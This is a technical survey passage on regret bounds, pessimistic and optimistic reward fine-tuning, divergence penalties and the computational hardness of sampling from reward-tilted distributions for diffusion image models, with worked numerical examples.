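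According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), even newer methods that avoid path probabilities when estimating the reward gradient usually use a path KL as the penalty. Training could therefore converge perfectly and still reach a biased optimum if the sampler is not memoryless. Using few denoising steps adds another problem. With ten or so, each step must cover a large change in noise level, but the uniqueness theorem for Adjoint Matching and the memoryless result both assume infinitely small steps. PI-FT's theorem allows large steps, but its condition on β becomes stricter as the noise variance per step grows.

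## Bounds when the reward is learned from people

Even perfect training can make a generator worse if the reward model is wrong about a few images. In the earlier example, the pretrained model makes dull, good and striking images with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. Suppose that people would score them 0, 1 and −1, so the reward model is wrong only about striking images, and that training always reaches the tilted distribution.

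| β | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL divergence | Mean squared reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no tuning) | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.28 | −0.602 | 2.84 | 11.53 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises slightly and then falls, which is over-optimisation. The true objective J, which also subtracts the penalty, has already fallen from 0.08 before tuning to 0.014 at β = 2. At β = 1 the squared reward error is 15 times its pretrained value because the misjudged images have become 15 times as common, even though the KL divergence of 0.33 would suggest mild tuning.

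Developers who checked the reward model on pretrained images would find it right 99 times out of 100. If annotators compared 100 pairs of such images, there would be a 13% chance that they saw no striking image.

### Small training error does not ensure small regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* turns this example into general theorems. Lukas (2025), who wrote the paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, summarises the results. The researchers call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below L. Error and regret are both measured as fractions of their largest possible values. For an image generator, the policy is the generator and the data distribution describes the images that annotators judged.

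One theorem is encouraging. If the data give every possible image a positive probability, they are safe for a small enough ε. When the policy makes a single decision and there is no penalty, the sufficient condition becomes roughly

ε < (L/√2) · (probability of the rarest image in the data),

and the general condition is tight up to a factor of √2. In the example, keeping the regret below half of its range would require an average error below 0.35% of the reward range. Some images that a real generator could make have a probability so close to zero that no achievable error would satisfy the condition.

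The other theorems fix ε first. A data distribution is unsafe if some bad generator makes only images whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can then give these images the top score, be right about everything else, and still pass the error test. If at least 1/ε bad generators exist and no two share an image, every data distribution is unsafe, because it must give too little probability to the images from at least one of them. At ε = 0.01, this requires 100 distinct kinds of bad image, which seem easy to find for most prompts.

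A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Lukas reports that comparisons drawn from the pretrained policy are still unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad response is rare enough. This is because an image with pretrained probability δ makes up about half of the tilted distribution's output once its learned reward exceeds the others by β log(1/δ). For δ = one in a million and β = 1, an overestimate of about 14 is enough, yet it adds only 0.000014 to the average error. Limiting the range of the reward model's scores helps, because it caps how strongly the tilt can favour any image.

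In these worst-case results, data counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model would pass the error test, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. The results rule out a guarantee based on training error alone, so a bound needs further information about where the reward model might be wrong.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

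Suppose a second function ĝ provides that information, with |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ ĝ(x) for every image x. Pessimism means training on r̂ − ĝ, the lowest value that the true reward could have. The regret identity holds for any learned reward, so it applies to r̂ − ĝ as well. Let q̃ be p_pre tilted by r̂ − ĝ. The two reward-error terms become

E_π[r − r̂ + ĝ] ≤ 2 E_π[ĝ] and E_p̂[r̂ − ĝ − r] ≤ 0.

The over-optimisation term can no longer be positive, because r̂ − ĝ never overrates an image. After dropping the helpful last term,

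**J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2 E_π[ĝ] + β KL(p̂ || q̃).**

The bound now depends on the reward uncertainty only for images from the comparison generator π. Without pessimism, it would also contain E_p̂[ĝ], the uncertainty on the tuned generator's own images, which training may have favored because of errors in the learned reward.

In the example, let ĝ be 0.1 for dull images, 0.3 for good ones and 4 for striking ones. The pessimistic rewards are −0.1, 0.7 and −1. At β = 1 the generator then makes good images 18% of the time and striking ones 0.4% of the time, and J rises to 0.135, close to the maximum of 0.138. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the true reward to 0.33, whereas the true reward of the generator tuned on r̂ alone fell to −0.60. The bound is loose, since it allows a regret of 0.31 at β = 1, about 100 times the actual regret.

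If the reward model were right and people did value striking images at 3, the same pessimistic generator would still avoid them, and its regret would be 0.147. The bound allows this much regret because the best generator would then make many images about which the reward model is uncertain.

### BRAID: pessimism with a fixed set of ratings

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to diffusion models. Its method, BRAID, fits a reward model r̂ and an uncertainty function ĝ to a fixed set of noisy numerical ratings, then tunes the generator to maximize r̂ − ĝ with a KL penalty. BRAID also tunes the distribution of the starting noise, so the exact optimum is the tilted distribution without initial-value bias.

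Let p_off be the distribution of the rated images. If the uncertainty function is valid with probability 1 − δ and training finds the exact optimum, then with the same probability, for every comparison generator π,

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2 √C_π · √(E_{p_off}[ĝ²]), where C_π = max_x π(x)/p_off(x).

The coverage term C_π is large if π often makes images that are rare among the rated ones. The bound follows from 2E_π[ĝ] because the average of ĝ is at most the square root of the average of ĝ², and the average of ĝ² under π is at most C_π times its average under p_off. The printed definition takes the maximum only over images that occur in the ratings, so the theorem also needs the assumption that π makes no other images. If π does make others, C_π should be infinite.

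A second bound allows some extrapolation. It assumes that the true reward is linear in a list of features φ(x), which may be infinitely long. The regret is then at most about √C̄_π · √(d̄³/n), where n is the number of ratings and d̄ is the effective number of features. C̄_π is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the average squared feature value on π's images to that on the rated images. Suppose there is one feature, which equals 1 or −1 on every rated image and 2 on every image from π. C_π is infinite because the two sets do not overlap, but C̄_π is only 4. Because d̄ is cubed, the bound can require a very large number of ratings. With d̄ = 100, C̄_π = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, it requires 100 million ratings to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

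Uehara and colleagues also explain why BRAID needs both penalties. The KL penalty keeps the generator near images that the pretrained model makes, but some of those are unrated. The uncertainty penalty accounts for unrated images but cannot use the pretrained model's information about what realistic images look like.

The BRAID image experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for simple prompts such as "cat" and "dog". The reward model was a small network on top of CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of features, and was fitted to the AVA dataset of rated photographs. The "true" reward was the LAION aesthetics predictor's score, set to zero if a vision-language model could not find the requested object, because the predictor gave high scores even to nearly identical images that ignored the prompt. BRAID beat both guidance and the same kind of tuning without pessimism, which quickly raised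 the learned reward but often produced images that no longer matched the prompt.

The result supports pessimism more than it tests the theorem. The referee was a pair of networks rather than people. The researchers chose settings such as the strength of pessimism and the length of training by querying that referee a limited number of times, which a strictly offline method could not do. The rated images were photographs, so C_π may be very large for generated images.

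### Whether neural reward models know their own errors

The guarantee requires ĝ to be at least as large as the error on every image the pretrained model can generate, however rare. According to Uehara and colleagues, such a function is available if the reward model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true reward exactly. They give two ways to construct it.

The first approach treats the last layer of the network as a fixed list of features. The uncertainty is then large when an image's features point in a direction that few rated images share. This is valid if the reward is truly linear in those features, but a neural network learns its features from data and may miss what people care about. If a six-fingered hand has the same features as a normal one, both get the same score and the same small uncertainty, so training can exploit the error without penalty.

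The second construction is the bootstrap, in which developers train M reward models on random resamples of the ratings and use the lowest of the M scores. This catches errors on which the models disagree. If five models were each equally likely to overrate or underrate an image, independently of the others, all five would overrate one image in 32, and a generator trained on the lowest score would move towards those images. Real bootstrap models share an architecture and most of their data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

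Held-out ratings can show that ĝ is too small on images like the rated ones, but establishing that it is large enough on the images tuning will find requires people to rate those images too. For neural reward models, calibrated uncertainty is therefore an assumption of the theorem, and nobody has established it for real image generators.

### SEIKO: optimism with new ratings

The best strategy changes when people can rate the tuned generator's images. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes SEIKO, which alternates between collecting ratings, refitting the reward model and tuning the generator. SEIKO adds the reward model's uncertainty to the predicted reward instead of subtracting it, so the generator tries images that might be very good. If those images are bad, the new ratings correct the reward model.

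The regret identity explains this reversal too. Training on r̂ + ĝ makes the error term for π at most zero, while the term for the tuned generator is at most 2E_p̂[ĝ]. That would be dangerous with fixed data. With new ratings, the uncertainty falls on the images that the generator actually makes. Over K rounds with generators p₁, …, p_K and uncertainty functions ĝ₁, …, ĝ_K, the theorem states

J(π) − (1/K) Σ_i J(p_i) ≤ (2/K) Σ_i E_{p_i}[ĝ_i].

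For rewards linear in d known features, the bound on average regret is of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many ratings. With d = 100 and the constant set to 1, a bound of 0.1 would take a million rounds of one rating each. Because the bound is on the average over all rounds, regret in any single round, including the last, may be higher.

SEIKO also penalises departure from the previous round's generator. Under the theorem's schedule, the target in round i is then the pretrained model tilted by the average of all the optimistic rewards so far. The regret identity gives the same bound without this penalty, so the penalty is not necessary for the guarantee, though it may stabilise training.

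In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetics predictor with 15,360 reward queries over four rounds. The scores include a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.00001.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SEIKO, feature-based uncertainty | 8.17 ± 0.33 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.77 ± 0.12 |
| One round of ratings, then tuning | 7.22 ± 0.18 |
| New ratings each round, no optimism or penalty for leaving the last round | 6.24 ± 0.28 |
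| Reinforcement learning on queried rewards | 6.13 ± 0.33 |
| Guidance | 5.78 ± 0.28 |

New ratings alone did not help, since the fourth method scored below the third. That comparison does not separate the effect of optimism from the effect of the extra penalty. The BRAID experiment also later showed that the predictor used for these scores would reward images that ignored the prompt, so the scores may overstate the improvement people would see.

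### Bounds for reward-conditioned diffusion

Some of the most complete statistical results are for diffusion models that take a learned reward as an input, rather than for generators tuned with one. After training such a model, developers can use it to generate images for a target reward *a*. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) gave the first bound for this method. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to pairwise preferences.

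The procedure starts with n₂ labelled examples and a much larger set of n₁ unlabelled ones. It fits a reward model to the labelled set, uses the model to score the unlabelled set and trains the conditional diffusion model on those scores. The bound needs strong assumptions:

- Every image is an exact linear function of d hidden numbers, so images lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional space.
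- The hidden numbers follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The reward is linear within the subspace and falls as an image leaves it.
- The class of networks contains the exact score.

The shortfall is a minus the average true reward of the generated images. Li and colleagues bound it by the sum of three errors. The first comes from the reward model and has order √(d/n₂), multiplied by a coverage factor that compares the target images with the labelled ones. The second comes from the diffusion model and is

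S(a) · a · (d²D + D²d)^(1/6) / n₁^(1/6),

where S(a) measures the distribution shift. The third is the reward lost by leaving the subspace. The theorem prints this last term with the wrong sign, since the paper defines the off-subspace part of the reward as negative or zero and a loss must increase the shortfall.

If the covariance of the hidden numbers is known, S(a) is of the order of max(a, d). Asking for a higher reward therefore increases the diffusion error linearly at first and quadratically once a exceeds d. The expected distance from the subspace also grows with a. Limiting this form of drift is a weak guarantee, because a generator could stay inside the subspace and still make only one picture.

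The sixth root makes the bound hard to use for images. If D = 16,384, as in Stable Diffusion, d = 100, the constant is 1 and there are five billion unlabelled images, the diffusion error is about 130 times a, so the bound can't be used to tell whether the generator gets near its target. Halving the error would take 64 times as many images. Li and colleagues also prove a version for smooth, nonlinear rewards and networks of a suitable size, but the diffusion error then falls only as n₁^(−2/(3(d+6))), apart from smaller factors. Even with d = 20, halving it would take about 550 billion times as much data.

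The reward-model error for pairwise preferences has nearly the same order as for numerical labels. The coverage factor depends on differences between the two images in each pair, so comparing near-duplicates gives little information. The theorem also assumes that the coefficients of the linear reward sum to zero. This excludes rewards that increase when every coordinate rises equally, even though comparisons could detect such rewards. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the assumption as a technical condition that does not reduce generality.

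They can also guarantee an average true reward at least as high as that of the labelled data, if a is only slightly above that average and the diffusion errors are small. This improvement guarantee is modest, but it shows that the method need not lower the average true reward under these assumptions.

The test with Stable Diffusion 1.5 used guidance, so it illustrates the theory without satisfying its conditions. The true reward was an image-recognition network with a random final layer, which happened to favour colourful scenes, and the predicted reward was learned from small labelled images. Raising the target from 1 to 16 increased the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward, and the pictures became more vivid and then visibly worse.

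### Why a KL penalty is not pessimism

The KL penalty keeps a generator close to the pretrained model on average, but this may not keep it where the reward model is accurate. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a reason in *The Importance of Online Data*, a theoretical study of language models. For a given KL divergence from the pretrained model, the probability of a response can increase by a factor as large as exp(KL/p), where p is its new probability. At a KL of 0.33, a kind of image that makes up 1% of the generator's output could be 200 trillion times as common as it was in the pretrained model's output.

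The earlier limit on how far a flaw can spread still gives some protection, but it improves very slowly with better data. If misjudged images have probability a before tuning, their probability after tuning is at most (KL + log 2)/log(1/a). At the same KL of 0.33, this limit is 11% when one in 10,000 images from the pretrained model is misjudged. Reducing the misjudged share to one in 100 million only halves the limit, to 5.6%.

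Song and colleagues prove a regret bound for KL-penalised training when the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. The tuned model's KL divergence is then at most 2R′/β, and the regret is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error on pretrained responses and C is the largest density ratio of any model within that KL limit. They conjecture that no useful bound is possible for such training when the data cover only the best policy, because the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism.

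The condition on C does not transfer directly to images. A generator of continuous images can concentrate a little probability on an ever smaller region while its KL divergence stays bounded, so C is infinite. However, the exact tilt has a density ratio of at most exp(R/β) when the learned rewards have range R. Using that ratio gives an over-optimisation bound of √(exp(R/β) · ε), which is finite but grows exponentially in 1/β.

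DPO needs even better coverage. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible responses, only two of which the pretrained model produces. A DPO solution can fit those two nearly perfectly and still move some probability to the third, which makes the KL divergence from the pretrained model infinite. Training on fresh samples with a KL penalty would detect that move. In a diffusion model, the tuned and pretrained denoising steps are Gaussians with equal variance, so each step's KL divergence at a given noisy image is finite, but it can still become very large at images missing from the preference data.

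Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p) = E_{p_pre}[ (p/p_pre − 1)² ].

χPO is a one-line change to DPO for language models. It has a proven guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good comparison policy, so the data need not cover every policy that training could produce.

A short derivation explains why this penalty works. Suppose annotators judged images from the pretrained model, and let ε be the mean squared reward error there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any generator p satisfies

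|E_p[r̂ − r]| ≤ √(ε · (1 + χ²(p))) ≤ (w/2)(1 + χ²(p)) + ε/(2w)

for any w > 0. A penalty of (w/2)χ²(p) therefore matches the possible error, as ĝ did, except for terms that do not depend on p. If a generator maximises the learned reward minus this penalty, its true reward is at most w(1 + χ²(π)) + ε/w below that of any π. With the best choice of w, the shortfall is at most 2√(ε(1 + χ²(π))), which depends on the coverage of π and not on that of the tuned generator.

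The chi-squared optimum multiplies probabilities by a linear function of the reward, cut off at zero, instead of an exponential. In the example, when its learned reward is 0.63, 10% of its images are striking and its true reward is 0.24. At the same learned reward, the KL tilt makes 15% striking images and has a true reward of 0.03. The chi-squared optimum still fails if the weight is too small. At w = 0.02, it makes only striking images.

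The inequality holds for images as well as text, but the chi-squared divergence depends on the probability of the final image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The version computed over the whole sampling path can be extremely large. For example, shifting a Gaussian so that the KL divergence is 10 gives 1 + χ² = exp(20), or about 485 million. A chi-squared bound is therefore informative only when the tuned model stays close to the original or the reward model is extremely accurate.

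### What comparisons can identify

Every bound so far assumes that the true reward is a fixed function that could be learned from more data. But comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels in the regret identity, so pessimism only requires a bound on the error that remains after the constant is removed.

All of a prompt's images share the same constant only if the comparisons, or the reward model's assumed form, connect them. If annotators compared photographs only with photographs and paintings only with paintings, the data alone would not determine how photographs rank against paintings. The scale of the reward also depends on an assumption about noise. If careless annotators choose as though every difference in reward were half as large, the fitted reward is half the true one, and tuning at β = 1 gives the optimum for β = 2 under the true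 reward.

Ignoring the constant can be an advantage when people give numerical ratings. Raters might, for example, score every picture of a sunset highly, whatever its quality. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fitting the ratings directly with fitting differences between ratings for the same prompt. Suppose the true reward is a learnable function of prompt and image plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, their error bound for direct fitting then includes a contribution from the prompt-only term that more data do not remove, and which is absent from their bound for fitting differences.

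Taking differences also makes better use of several images per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and ten images each, one error term that depends on the size of the ratings shrinks with the number of images (10,000) rather than the number of prompts (1,000). But for linear reward models, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better, because taking differences removes the bias but can increase the variance.

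Disagreement between annotators is harder to remove. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study M sources of feedback over K rounds of general reinforcement learning. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from those of one ideal judge by a total of at most ω. Their algorithm has total regret of order √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can instead give regret of order ω√K.

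For K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, with constants set to 1, these formulas give 100 for the careful algorithm and 5,000 for pooling. But if each source is wrong by 1% in every round, ω grows to 0.01K, and the average regret per round never goes to zero. The theory also measures regret against the one ideal judge, who may not exist when people simply have different tastes.

A single fitted reward can rank two images in the wrong order for the group as a whole. Suppose 70% of annotators value image x above image y by 1, while the other 30% value it below y by 4. Pooled together, the annotators choose x 51.7% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives x a reward 0.07 higher than y. Yet the average value of x across people is 0.5 lower than that of y, if it makes sense to compare their values on one scale. More comparisons would not correct this error, but they would make the bootstrap models'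 estimates converge, so the uncertainty penalty would disappear.

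## Proofs of computational hardness and of efficient cases

KL-penalised tuning aims at the tilted distribution. Having a formula for this distribution does not guarantee a fast way to sample from it, even when the reward is known and the pretrained network gives the exact score at every point and noise level. For some very simple rewards, no algorithm can sample quickly from every such tilt unless a widely held conjecture is false. For others, there are fast algorithms with proven guarantees.

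Rejection sampling of pretrained images, as in the method of Anil and colleagues, always works when the reward is bounded, but it can be slow. If the reward has range R, each accepted image takes at most exp(R/β) tries on average. This bound is 148 for R/β = 5, and about 11 trillion for a reward range of 0.3 with β = 0.01, the value Han and colleagues used in their tests. Hardness results therefore concern rewards whose range, in units of β, grows with the number of coordinates d. From here on β = 1, so the reward r stands for r/β.

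### How a hardness proof works

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time given a solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is in BPP. Researchers prove that sampling is hard by turning an NP-hard problem into a tilted distribution whose samples reveal the answer.

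### Hiding a secret in an image

Restoring a damaged image is a special case of tilting. Suppose a camera records an image x as y = Mx + noise, where M is a known matrix and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. The posterior distribution of x given y is then p_pre tilted by −‖Mx − y‖²/(2s²). *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling from this posterior can be infeasible even when sampling from p_pre is fast. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, which modern cryptography also assumes.

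The basic idea is to use "images" that consist of random bits b followed by f(b), where f is a one-way function. Such images are easy to generate, but if the camera records only the second half, a posterior sample reveals b and so inverts f. This first attempt has a gap because many pairs (b, f(b)) contribute to the score at intermediate noise levels. The score may then be infeasible to compute, in which case no diffusion model could represent these images.

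Gupta and colleagues close the gap by encoding each bit of f(b) in one coordinate, which follows a Gaussian restricted to evenly spaced values. The bit determines whether those values shift by half a spacing. Heavy noise blurs the spacing and leaves an ordinary Gaussian. Under light noise, rounding to the nearest allowed value recovers the bit. A network of polynomial size can therefore approximate the score well at every noise level, but sampling from the posterior remains computationally hard.

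Rejection sampling with m measurements takes time exponential in m. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, no general method does much better. The same limit covers particle methods, which run many sampling paths at once and keep the promising ones, so in the worst case they would need exponentially many paths.

### Ising models

In *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, Bruna and Han (2024) reach a similar conclusion without using cryptography. Their base distribution is uniform on the corners of a cube, so each coordinate is independently +1 or −1, like an image of random black and white pixels. Tilting it by the reward −½xᵀQx, for a symmetric matrix Q, gives an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets.

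Earlier work on Ising models shows, under an assumption much like the one above, that no polynomial-time sampler works in general once the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q exceeds 2. There is weaker evidence that this is already true once the gap exceeds 1. Only the gap matters because x_i² is always 1 on the cube, so adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Q changes every reward by the same constant. The hardness persists even when narrow Gaussians replace the cube's sharp corners.

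Bruna and Han also give an efficient method for milder cases. They start the ordinary pretrained sampler from partly noised images reweighted by a stronger quadratic reward, chosen so that the output follows the posterior exactly. The method pays off when the new starting distribution is easier to sample than the posterior. Let κ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue λ_max of Q to the smallest, and let χ be the largest variance, in any direction, that the base can have after multiplication by a Gaussian bump of inverse variance λ_max. A sufficient condition for fast sampling is

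χ < κ / ((κ − 1) λ_max).

On the cube, χ = 1 and the condition is equivalent to a gap below 1, so the method works up to the point where the evidence of hardness begins.

### One direction is enough

These constructions use rewards that depend on many directions in image space. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra and colleagues prove that a single direction is enough. They start from PARTITION, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a list w of d integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Put +1 on the integers in one group and −1 on those in the other. The sums are equal exactly when ⟨w, x⟩ = 0, so the reward is

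r(x) = −(d + 5) ⟨w, x⟩².

The proof has four steps.

1. The base is again uniform on the ±1 cube. After noising to √(1 − σ²) · x_0 + σz, each coordinate is an independent mixture of two Gaussians. With t = √(1 − σ²), its score is (t · tanh(t x_i/σ²) − x_i)/σ², so the exact "pretrained network" is a one-line formula.
2. Every solution has reward 0. At any other corner ⟨w, x⟩ is a nonzero integer, so the reward is at most −(d + 5). If x is a solution then so is −x, which gives the solutions a total weight of at least 2. All the other corners together weigh at most 2^d · e^(−(d+5)), which is below 0.01. The tilted distribution therefore gives solutions a probability of at least 200/201.
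3. Suppose an algorithm samples from the tilt with a Wasserstein error of at most 1/4. Round each coordinate of its output to +1 or −1. A sample that rounds to the wrong corner is at a distance of at least 1 from the right one, so this can happen to at most (1/4)² = 1/16 of samples. The rounded output is a solution at least 93% of the time.
4. Compute ⟨w, x⟩ for the rounded output and answer "yes" if it is zero. A "yes" is always correct, and if a solution exists, one run finds it with probability at least 0.93.

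For w = (1, 2, 3), two of the eight corners are solutions, because 1 + 2 = 3. The pretrained model samples a solution a quarter of the time. At the other six corners, |⟨w, x⟩| is at least 2, so their weights are at most e^(−32). After tilting, these corners appear about once in 80 trillion samples.

As Moitra and colleagues note, the theorem rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and in the size of the image vectors, but not algorithms whose time may also grow polynomially with the coefficients of the reward. They think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, but leave the question open. This limitation arises because PARTITION is hard only when the integers are exponentially large; for small integers, a table of all reachable sums solves it quickly. With 100 integers of 100 bits each, the reward's coefficients would be around 10^62, far larger than those of any practical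 reward.

Another theorem, for positive quadratic rewards that depend on many directions, does not have this caveat. It uses MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The reward is d + 100 times the number of links cut, which is a convex quadratic with moderate coefficients, and the tilt concentrates on the best splits.

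### Linear rewards

A linear reward ⟨v, x⟩ is always tractable. To derive the shifted-score formula given earlier, again write t = √(1 − σ²). The density of the noised tilt at x is proportional to

∫ p_pre(x_0) · exp( ⟨v, x_0⟩ − ‖x − t x_0‖²/(2σ²) ) dx_0.

Completing the square in t x_0 turns the exponent into

⟨v, x⟩/t − ‖x + σ²v/t − t x_0‖²/(2σ²) + constant.

The first term does not involve x_0 and moves outside the integral. What remains inside is the ordinary noised density p_σ at a shifted point. The noised tilt is therefore proportional to exp(⟨v, x⟩/t) · p_σ(x + σ²v/t), and the gradient of its logarithm is

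v/t + ∇ log p_σ(x + σ²v/t).

An ordinary diffusion sampler with this score samples from the tilted distribution. If all images lie in a ball of known radius, Moitra and colleagues bound the running time by a polynomial in d, the radius and the inverse of the Wasserstein error. The bound does not depend on the strength of the reward. By contrast, rejection sampling on the ±1 cube with d = 100 and every entry of v equal to 10 would need about 10^30 tries, because the tilted distribution puts almost all its probability on the all-(+1) corner.

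As before, the guarantee depends on exact scores, because the shifted points can lie far from any noised training image.

### Convex rewards that depend on a few directions

Linear tilts can serve as building blocks for harder ones. For any number u,

exp(u²/2) = E[exp(uz)], where z is standard Gaussian.

This identity, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, turns the tilt by ½⟨ℓ, x⟩² into a mixture of linear tilts by z⟨ℓ, x⟩. The algorithm picks a value of z and then samples the corresponding linear tilt. Picking z with the right probability requires the average of exp(z⟨ℓ, x⟩) over the pretrained model's images, and rare images can dominate that average. Moitra and colleagues therefore move from 0 to z in small steps and use samples from the tilt at each step to estimate the ratio of the next average to the current one.

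With r directions, z has r coordinates, and the algorithm tabulates these averages on a grid whose size grows exponentially with r. Alternating between drawing x given z and z given x would be simpler but can get stuck. If the images form two clusters on opposite sides of zero, a positive z leads to an x from the positive cluster, which leads to another positive z.

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend the idea from quadratics to every convex reward of k directions. The reward has the form f(Ax), where A maps an image to k numbers, f has slope at most L, and Ax stays in a ball of radius R. Their algorithm covers this ball with m points, spaced so that every point of the ball is within 1/(2L) of one of them, and takes the tangent plane ℓ_i to f at each. A convex function lies above its tangents, and these are dense enough that

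G = 1 + log Σ_i exp(ℓ_i) satisfies f ≤ G ≤ f + 1 + log m, with m ≤ (1 + 4LR)^k.

Since exp(G) is a sum of m exponentials of linear functions, the tilt by G is a mixture of m linear tilts. The algorithm samples from this mixture and accepts each image with probability exp(f − G), so the accepted images follow the tilt by f. The acceptance rate is at least 1/(2.72m).

The limit on m grows quickly with k, the number of directions the reward depends on. If LR = 5, the limit is 21 for k = 1, 441 for k = 2, about 4 million for k = 5 and 17 trillion for k = 10. The reward's range is then at most 10, so plain rejection from the pretrained model takes at most about 22,000 tries on average, whatever the reward's shape. The new bound on the number of tries is lower only for k = 1 and k = 2. For a reward ten times as strong, plain rejection could take 10^43 tries, and the new bound is lower up to k =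 18. The theorem is therefore useful for strong rewards that depend on few directions.

This approach cannot handle concave rewards, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials with positive weights is always convex. In a model that works on pixels, a reward for overall brightness is linear, but a reward for brightness close to a target is a negative quadratic in one direction, and therefore concave. Reward models fitted to human judgements are further from the theory. Even the LAION aesthetics predictor, which is linear in features that another network extracts from the image, need not be linear or convex in the image itself.

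### Moving images instead of reweighting them

The choice of penalty also affects the difficulty. The same paper considers the objective

E_q[r] − λ W₂²(q, p_pre),

where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance. Given any way of moving each pretrained image y to a new image x, the objective averages r(x) − λ‖x − y‖² over the pairs. Each y can therefore be treated separately, and the best generator draws y from the pretrained model and moves it to

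T(y) = the x that maximises r(x) − λ‖x − y‖².

If r is concave, this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. So the class of rewards that contains the PARTITION reward is easy under a Wasserstein penalty, although it is hard under a KL penalty.

Moitra and colleagues illustrate the difference in one dimension. The pretrained model is an equal mixture of N(−2, 0.49) and N(2, 0.49), the reward is −0.15(x − 2)² and λ = 0.15. The two quadratic terms then have equal weight, so each image moves halfway to 2 and T(y) = 1 + y/2. The following comparison is exact and uses a weight of 1 on the KL penalty.

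| | Pretrained | KL tilt | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of the two modes | −2 and 2 | −1.49 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Share of images in the right-hand mode | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Images within 0.35 of zero | 0.9% | 0.9% | 34% |

The KL tilt and the Wasserstein solution have similar average rewards, but the KL tilt changes how often each mode occurs, while the Wasserstein solution moves one mode into a region where the pretrained model generates almost no samples. If the modes were cats and dogs, half of the Wasserstein solution's images might be blends of the two.

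In the PARTITION example, take w = (1, 2, 3), the reward −8⟨w, x⟩² and λ = 1. Solving the easier problem moves the corner (1, 1, 1) to (0.58, 0.15, −0.27), where ⟨w, x⟩ is only 0.05. The reward there is close to its maximum, but the point is no longer a corner and does not describe a split of the integers.

A reward that is a neural network fitted to human choices poses a further risk. Maximising its score minus the squared distance from a given image is a standard way to create an adversarial example, an image changed almost invisibly so that a network gives the wrong output. The Wasserstein penalty allows many such small changes, so over-optimisation would remain a problem.

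The method has a practical advantage over linear tilting because it uses the pretrained model only for ordinary sampling and never needs the score at distant points. If the reward is concave and the set of allowed images is convex, T also never increases the distance between two images, so it does not amplify the pretrained sampler's Wasserstein error.

Convexity now causes the difficulty. Moitra and colleagues show, by a reduction from MAX-CUT, that convex quadratic rewards are hard under a fixed limit on Wasserstein distance. Rewards that depend on only a few directions remain manageable whether they are convex, concave or neither, though the computation grows exponentially with the number of directions. For these rewards, the objective is guaranteed to be close to its maximum, but the samples may come from a near-optimal distribution other than the optimal one.

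| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | fast | fast |
| Negative quadratic, one direction | hard if coefficients can be exponentially large | fast |
| Convex, k directions | exponential only in k | exponential only in k |
| Convex quadratic, many directions | hard | hard |

### Consequences for fine-tuning

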